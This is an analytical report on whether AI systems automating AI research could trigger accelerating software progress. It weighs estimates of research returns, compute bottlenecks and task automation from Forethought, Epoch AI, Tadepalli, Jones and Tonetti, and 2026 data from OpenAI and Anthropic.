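Developers can run better AI software immediately on the chips they already own. A developer that halves the computing needed for the same results can run twice as many AI systems without buying hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly for this reason.

AI could therefore keep improving even if chips did not. If AI systems did all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up with an r above one and slow down with an r below one, as in chip research.

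Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the difference. Suppose software efficiency takes a month to double when AI takes over the research. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

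### Why software progress is hard to measure

The simplest estimate of r for AI software, as for chips, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For software, researchers have to infer both rates from patchy data.

The error bars on estimates of software progress for language models range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its best estimate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. That is well above the threefold rate used in most estimates of r, partly because it is meant to include post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses.

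Some apparent gains also depend on uncounted compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. This is a 30-fold gain in efficiency if we ignore the compute used to train the larger model.

Most of the data also concern training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how much computing its models need when they work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models two to four times as efficient to run. On that basis, r for running models could be as little as half of r for training them.

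Research effort is also hard to define. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could measure research on chess programs by counting the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which makes r look lower. Even with 66 years of data on the US economy, they could not reject the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

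### Computer chess and other software

Tamay Besiroglu applied economists' models of research to machine learning in a 2020 dissertation. In 2024, he, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho published the estimates that most later work on AI software starts from. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine.

Stockfish's developers estimate how many points each new version adds to the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 99 points, so Erdil and colleagues counted a version 99 points stronger as twice as efficient. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

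Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, when they fitted a statistical model to 255 measurements of efficiency.

The large gap arises because Stockfish was not on a steady path. With the fitted values of about 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish improved much faster than that, but its growth would have slowed even if testing had kept expanding at the same rate. Dividing the two growth rates assumes that efficiency could have kept growing at the observed rate.

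An r of 0.83 is only about 1.2 standard errors below one, so the chess data do not rule out acceleration. The estimate could also be biased if developers ran more tests whenever they saw promising ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than other software because chess has the best data, but calls the result weak evidence against acceleration.

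For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject. Because one growth rate cannot determine all the parameters, they began with a very wide range of possible values, centred on an r of one, and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
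|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (training compute) | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (experience needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the data behind it are weak. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual doubling time for Moore's law with another study's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Computer vision is much closer to today's AI research, and its range includes values both above and below one.

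### One growth rate and three measures of effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the analysis in 2025 using counts of published papers and extended it to language models. Their central estimates of r were about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

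Ho and Whitfill then measured research effort differently, using OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending since late 2022. They kept the estimate that software efficiency grows about threefold a year, which is 110% a year when compounded continuously. On the same basis, OpenAI's staff grew by 85% a year and its compute spending by 130%.

With staff as the only measure of effort, r is 110/85, or 1.3. But OpenAI's researchers also had far more computing for their experiments each year. To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a share of 59%. A more detailed calculation gave about 75%, and they settled on two-thirds:

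growth of research effort = (2/3 × 130%) + (1/3 × 85%) = 115%

r = 110% / 115% ≈ 0.96

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | r for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | about 58% (implied by r) | 1.9 |
| OpenAI staff | 85% | 1.3 |
| OpenAI staff and compute | 115% | 0.96 |

Changing the measure of research effort moves r from well above one to just below it, even when the assumed rate of software progress stays the same. The assumed rate matters at least as much. With staff and compute as the measure, r is exactly one if software efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, and the estimate predicts acceleration only if growth is faster than that. No one can measure software progress precisely enough to tell threefold growth from 3.2-fold. Across Epoch AI's estimates of twofold to 50-fold, r ranges from 0.6 to 3.4, and the best guess of tenfold gives an r of 2.

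### Compute growth and borrowed ideas

An r of 0.96 applies when staff and compute grow together. If AI researchers multiplied while the stock of chips stayed fixed, only the labour part of research effort would grow. In the simplest model, labour accounts for a third of research effort, so the r that matters for acceleration is a third of the original, or about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill's higher estimates from paper counts would also fall below one, to about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for computer vision.

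Forethought lowers r by only a quarter to account for the loss of compute growth, compared with two-thirds in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. It makes the smaller correction for two reasons. First, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. Second, growing compute may have helped researchers less than it seems. The most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments a developer can run has hardly risen.

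The same argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If progress depends on large experiments and a developer cannot run more of them, extra AI researchers will have little to work with. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets opposite answers on whether labour can replace compute, depending on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

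Ideas borrowed from other fields and organizations also bias the estimates. Language models use "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and this idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of papers about language excludes that work. Counting OpenAI's staff similarly leaves out what its researchers learn from universities and other companies.

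Ho and Whitfill think that this omission probably makes the estimate of r too low. Universities' staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so a broader measure of research effort would grow more slowly than OpenAI's. If total effort grew by 80% a year instead of 115%, for example, r would be about 1.4. But academics may contribute less per person than company researchers, because they often cannot test whether their methods work in very large models.

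### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

Both Forethought papers start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it for what it leaves out. The first, from March 2025, also covers the other fields and computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. After allowing for post-training and for gains in capability that efficiency measures miss, Forethought's best guess was an r of 1 to 4. Assuming a fixed stock of chips lowered that range to between 0.5 and 2.

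The August 2025 paper gives a number for each step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer move on to larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy gains run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

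The first adjustment is needed because a developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a better model instead of training an equally good one with less compute. Forethought estimated how many more AI researchers would be as useful as that improvement. Small machine learning experiments suggested that doubling the effective compute used in training was as useful as doubling the number of researchers about 1.7 times, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5 times. Forethought chose 2, which doubles r.

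The final estimate of r is close to the starting one only because large corrections cancel out. The upward corrections multiply r by almost three, the downward ones divide it by more than three, and most of them are judgement calls. If the loss of compute growth divided r by three, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, and the other factors stayed the same, the result would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Forethought allows for errors of this size by giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and estimates a chance of about 60% that progress would at first accelerate.

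Forethought also made an estimate that excludes gains in capability. It lowered the starting figure to about 1, because gains in training efficiency overstate gains in the efficiency of running models, then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as using smaller models for easier tasks. This estimate omits the speculative doubling, but also the reductions for fixed hardware and for easy gains running out, so it is not a more cautious substitute for the 1.2.

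### Gains that appear only at larger scale

The fourth step in the table concerns algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. As developers built larger systems, researchers could look for methods that worked at scales nobody had tried before, and some of these were probably easy to find. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would lose that source of easy discoveries.

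Forethought estimates the effect of growing scale from two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to growing scale and multiplies r by 9/16. But the studies also used different methods and covered different years, so scale may not explain all of the difference.

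The problem could be worse for language models. Most of the gains in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues came from two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. Epoch AI points out that existing models of software progress leave out this effect of scale, and could therefore greatly overstate what research effort achieves. Suppose software efficiency really grows tenfold a year, but half of this growth, measured in logarithms, comes from running known methods at larger scale. The r of 2 calculated from OpenAI's staff and compute then falls back to 1.

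Improvements in data may depend less on scale. Developers have replaced much of their raw web text with filtered and artificially generated material, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data. Models also improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale alone. If better data were the main source of progress, AI researchers might be able to produce more of it without larger training runs. In Epoch AI's newsletter, the author considers self-sustaining acceleration less likely than before looking into the evidence, but doesn't rule it out.

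### How long the returns could last

Any estimate of r from past data may also be too high for the period after AI takes over the research, because researchers will already have found many of the easier improvements by then. To gauge how quickly r might fall, Forethought estimated how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI software could become by comparing AI training with human learning. By one estimate, a person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations as the person grows up and learns. Forethought assumes that training the first AI system able to automate AI research would take about 10^28, so training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. The brain is probably far from the limit of efficiency, since people see relatively little data and spend much of their time on things unrelated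 to their work. Forethought guesses that software could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond human learning. With uncertainty about the first step included, the total is six to 16 orders of magnitude.

Forethought assumes that r falls linearly to zero over this distance, measured in doublings. It puts the total at about ten orders of magnitude and assumes software will cover about three of them by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2. After that, r would drop below one once software had covered a sixth of the remaining distance. If that remaining distance were 11 orders of magnitude, acceleration would end after training efficiency had improved roughly 70-fold.

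The straight-line decline in returns is a guess, and returns could fall much earlier if further progress needs huge experiments. The distance to the limits is even less certain, since some of the gains that Forethought adds together may overlap.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of historical data will settle the question. Economists designed the idea production function for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude in a few years. The function also sets no hard limit on parallel work, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Experiments could test some of these assumptions directly.

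Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, then comparing how much compute the new algorithms and the new data each save. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider rapid self-improvement less likely, although AI systems might also become good at producing and filtering data.

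A second experiment would randomly assign researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. This would help answer the question on which Forethought differs most from Ho and Whitfill. Random assignment would avoid a problem with past data, in which the best-funded teams may also have had the best researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also announces plans for randomised trials.

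Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test new algorithms at a series of increasing scales. If small training runs reliably predict which methods will work in large ones, AI researchers could make progress with cheap experiments. But checking this at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

AI developers could help more simply by reporting how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Outsiders need this breakdown to estimate r, and the OpenAI calculation takes it from a single year's budget. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report standard indicators of their research.

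### Much closer to one than chips

Halving the chip estimate of about 5 would still leave r well above one, but an error of that size would move most of the software estimates to the other side of one. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, the estimate from chess is 0.83, the estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute is 0.96, and Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency gains. The evidence supports only a value near one, uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction.

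The chip estimate is also less affected by the problem that distorted simple division for chess. Transistor counts and research effort both grew fairly steadily for four decades, so the ratio of their growth rates should be close to r. AI software has a much shorter record, during which the number of researchers, the supply of compute and probably the rate of progress all changed quickly.

Software could still contribute at least as much to progress as chips, even if its r is much lower. With the OpenAI figures, software efficiency grows about threefold a year because research effort is growing about as fast. Chip companies have made steady progress with much slower growth in effort. If AI suddenly supplied far more researchers in both fields, returns would be higher in the chip industry, but software developers could use their own results sooner.

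When r is close to one, its exact value also makes little difference at first. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and λ is 0.3, the median Forethought uses after allowing for fixed compute, then ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about 11 months if r stayed at 0.9 and about nine months if it stayed at 1.1. Thirty doublings would take about 43 months with r at 0.9 and 23 months with r at 1.1.

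## How far AI can replace human researchers and experiments

Even with an r above one, AI progress will accelerate only if extra AI labour keeps producing extra research. It may stop doing so if research needs something that AI systems can't supply, such as people for some tasks or more computing for experiments than developers have. The scarce input would then limit how fast research advances, however many AI researchers there were. This applies to chips, with an r of perhaps 5, as much as to software, with an r near one.

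### The ceiling on unlimited AI labour

Economists often describe how inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research, it combines labour, L, with the computing available for experiments, K:

S = [a · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

S is research effort, and S, K and L all equal one at the start. The weight a is compute's initial share of research spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

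With σ and a both at one half, the formula becomes

S = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If compute stays fixed while labour grows tenfold, research effort rises to 2/1.1, or about 1.8 times its starting level. A thousandfold increase raises it to 1.998. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research effort and, if λ is one, the initial pace of progress.

The table shows research effort for other values of σ, again with fixed compute and equal weights.

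| Labour relative to the start | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100× | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000× | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| 100,000× | 2.0 | 20 | 320 | 25,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below one, the ceiling is (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ)), where a is compute's share of spending. The ceiling is very sensitive to both a and σ. With σ at 0.83, it falls from 32 to about 8 if compute's share is two-thirds instead of half. Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds for OpenAI.

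Acceleration ends well before research effort reaches the ceiling. With fixed compute, progress speeds up only while r times the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more labour is greater than one. That gain starts at 0.5% in the table and shrinks as labour grows if σ is below one. With an r of 5, acceleration stops once labour has grown fourfold if σ is 0.5, or about a thousandfold if σ is 0.83. With an r of 1.2, acceleration never starts, and progress slows much as it would with a fixed human workforce.

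### Estimates from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used. The data run from 2014 to 2024 but contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

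In the simpler of the two specifications, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of compute.

The other specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments must grow in size with a company's largest models, so doubling the size of those models halves the number of experiments a given amount of compute allows. Training runs grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests they could not replace the more expensive experiments with researchers. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative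 σ is impossible in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates imply opposite forecasts. If AI can do everything a human researcher does and the amount of compute stays fixed, lasting acceleration requires the following.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration |
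|---|---|
| σ above one | r above one |
| σ equal to one | r × labour's share of spending above one |
| σ below one | β below zero |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fall by two-thirds when compute stops growing because of the condition for a σ of one.

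If experiments must match the largest models in scale, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a developer can run, because they save the same proportion of compute in experiments and in full training runs. If runs at a thousandth of full scale are informative, a developer can do a thousand times as many, but that gain comes only once. To keep increasing the number, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that more research could improve those predictions.

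Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The near-zero estimate therefore depends only on how staff numbers changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

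They also doubt the simpler specification because its result changes when they control for training compute. This objection is weak because their figure for research compute is just training compute divided by three, so such a control would change almost any result. A better reason for doubt is that companies expanded their training runs for reasons other than cheap chips, so what looks like an ability to replace people with compute may be a decision to build larger models.

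### Whether estimates from factories apply

Without good data on AI research, some sceptics rely on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a similar value in AI research would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.87 for economists' estimates. If labour and compute are weighted equally, this range implies a maximum pace of software progress between 2 and 100 times today's.

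Forethought thinks such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while full automation could raise it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings in the table, but it doesn't show that σ is higher than economists think, because compute could also become a tighter constraint outside the range of the data.

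A more persuasive argument is that most estimates measure what happens within a year or so, before companies can reorganise production around the input that has become abundant. Over longer periods, σ appears to be closer to one. A factory might need decades to reorganise, but Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could redesign their own work in days or weeks. They could plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, or concentrate on improvements that need little compute. A lack of compute would stop progress only if it held back all of these approaches.

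Factory data also compare workforces that differ in size rather than ability. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but better judgement about which experiments to run could plausibly save a lot of compute.

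The history of AI gives some evidence against the pessimistic specification. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs than it could ten years ago. Forethought argues that if such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed. It does not appear to have slowed, although part of the measured progress may have come from the growth in scale.

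Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible. It thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would probably speed up software progress at least tenfold, and concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, it expects limited compute to make little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. But under the formula, the difference is already substantial with a thousand times as much labour, when research effort rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only tenfold if σ is 0.83.

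Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Long training runs could cause delays even if σ is high. Chan and colleagues note that these runs can take three months or more, though developers can keep improving a model after its main training run.

### Doing more tasks, and doing them with less compute

Research could also stall on tasks that AI cannot do. Tadepalli divides AI research into many complementary tasks, so extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Here σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. AI can do a share f of the tasks, and people must do the rest.

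AI can improve in two ways in this model. Greater capability raises f, and greater efficiency raises the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do. Doing the same task better with the same compute counts as greater efficiency. Compute here means the compute used to run the AI researchers, not their experiments.

If only efficiency improved, the remaining human tasks would hold research back. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort could not exceed

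(human researchers) × (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value used in *GATE*. At that value, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort about sixfold if half of the tasks are automated, 370-fold if 90% are, and more than 130,000-fold if 99% are. Part of the gain comes from people concentrating on the tasks that AI has not taken over.

If AI systems became more capable but not more efficient, developers would have to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Research effort cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. For example, if a company's AI systems supplied nine times as much labour as its staff, automating more tasks could never raise research effort more than tenfold. Efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour, as population growth increases the supply of human researchers.

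Lasting acceleration therefore requires both kinds of improvement, and each has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Both must exceed one, and the lower of the two determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human-only share shrinks fast enough.

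Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 92% a year and research staff at leading AI companies by 86%, both continuously compounded. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Nobody publishes a full list of when AI mastered each AI research task, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs. Software progress alone would shrink the human-only share by about 69% a year, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

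To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too poor for a precise forecast.

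Whether both conditions hold depends most on the growth rate of efficiency. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would together remove 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth by efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The 92% estimate averages very different numbers. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models on a set of science questions, after subtracting hardware improvements. The other half is split equally among training efficiency for language models, training efficiency for image recognition, and the scale-independent gains in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which were only about 9% a year. Leaving out the scale-independent gains raises efficiency returns to about 1.26, and using them alone lowers the figure to about 0.1. The case for acceleration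 therefore depends heavily on how much software progress would continue without larger training runs.

The capability estimate looks safer, but it depends on how much research work consists of very long tasks. Tadepalli fitted that part of the distribution to 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Applying the result to projects that last months is a large extrapolation. When he instead fitted the distribution to tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automated much less of the remaining work, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4.

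Company data also suggest slower automation. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The human share fell from 99% to 74% in those five months, a continuous rate of decline of about 70% a year. Tadepalli's method implies a rate of about 250% a year when it includes the effect of larger training runs. If software caused 46% of the change at Anthropic, capability returns would be just under one. Five months of data from one company, early in the process, aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is optimistic.

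Tadepalli leaves out limits on the compute available for experiments and training. Even if both of his conditions held, progress could slow because AI researchers couldn't run enough experiments. On the other hand, the model treats an AI system's ability to choose research directions better than any person as just an efficiency gain on one task, although such judgement could make every experiment more valuable.

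### Weak links in the wider economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the strongest economic case that AI's effects will be slow. It treats the tasks in an economy as links in a chain, where the weakest links limit total output. It uses a σ of 0.3 between tasks, well below Tadepalli's value.

The history of computers suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If substitution were easy, businesses should have spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it became cheaper.

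Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while output from the others stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula for the ceiling on research with fixed compute also applies to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.75 instead, infinite productivity in that cognitive work would raise output 3.4-fold.

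Automating new tasks produces much larger gains than improving performance on tasks that are already automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Tadepalli's capability condition reflects the same idea, that getting better at old tasks eventually achieves little unless AI also takes on new ones.

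Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up the discovery of ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In this simulation, weak links delay the explosion but do not prevent it, even with an assumed r for ideas of only about one third.

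The historical estimates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each period. They call this measurement "heroic". On their central estimate, machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that gap nearly disappears.

The argument also applies better to the whole economy than to AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include caring for a patient with dementia and rewiring an old building. AI research has few such tasks because most of it happens on computers.

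Jones and Tonetti disagree with Tadepalli mainly about the speed of automation. In their simulations, businesses initially automate 1.7% or 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 69% in Tadepalli's estimate for AI research. If Tadepalli used their σ of 0.3, his figure for capability returns would still be about 1.9, and with a σ of zero it would be about 1.35. So a low σ doesn't rule out acceleration if AI takes over research tasks as fast as he estimates.

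Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection about the economy. The author expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. How long people will be needed for those decisions is partly an empirical question.

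### What AI research agents can do now

AI agents already do a large part of the work at leading developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) points out. The figures also exclude work that nobody tried to delegate, so they probably overstate the share of all research that agents could do.

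Success varies widely between tasks. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These uneven results make weak links important. If a project needs all three kinds of work, people still have to do much of the coding, even if monitoring takes almost no effort.

People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would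 keep this advantage for long.

Agents also need people to judge their work. Infobae reports that other OpenAI researchers said agents still lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", low-quality output that people have to review closely before scaling it up. Using more agents therefore requires more review, and reviewers can become the scarce input.

Chan and colleagues collect mixed evidence on whether AI can replace human researchers. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. In some situations, AI systems are also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in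 hours or days. So AI can sometimes replace people at every stage of a small project but still need them for particular problems. If a model cannot solve a problem at all, running more copies of it may not help.

Infobae describes an internal OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. AI already seems to be a good substitute for a person for that kind of help.

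In the survey, researchers also said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If compute accounts for 59% of research spending, as in OpenAI's 2024 budget, and σ is one, losing either amount would cut total research effort by about 19%. This implies, as a rough estimate, that the agents raise research effort by about a quarter. The estimate is similar if σ is one half.

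That is a modest gain for the amount of AI labour involved. Infobae reports that by October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 workdays of agent effort per calendar day. If a day of agent work could fully replace a day of human work, research effort should have risen several-fold. Either the agents' work is worth much less per day or other inputs are holding research back, and the survey doesn't show which.

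Compute may become a tighter limit as agents improve. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But researchers were using agents more and also had more compute, so the record does not show that agents can replace compute. A better test would be whether the rate of useful discoveries keeps rising at a company whose agents improve while its compute stays fixed.

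## Chips, software and investment in one model

Chip research and software research draw on the same supply of AI labour, and progress in either field increases that supply. An estimate for one field alone therefore leaves out part of the feedback. Davidson and colleagues combine the two fields with the rest of the economy in one model and derive the condition under which growth becomes explosive.

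### How the loops connect

The supply of AI labour grows with effective compute, so companies can increase it by buying more chips, improving chips or improving software.

The model contains a technological loop and an economic loop. In the technological loop, better chips or software increase AI labour, which improves chips and software further. In the economic loop, AI labour raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more research and more chips. The economic loop could operate even if chips and software stopped improving, because companies could spend income from AI on more of the same chips.

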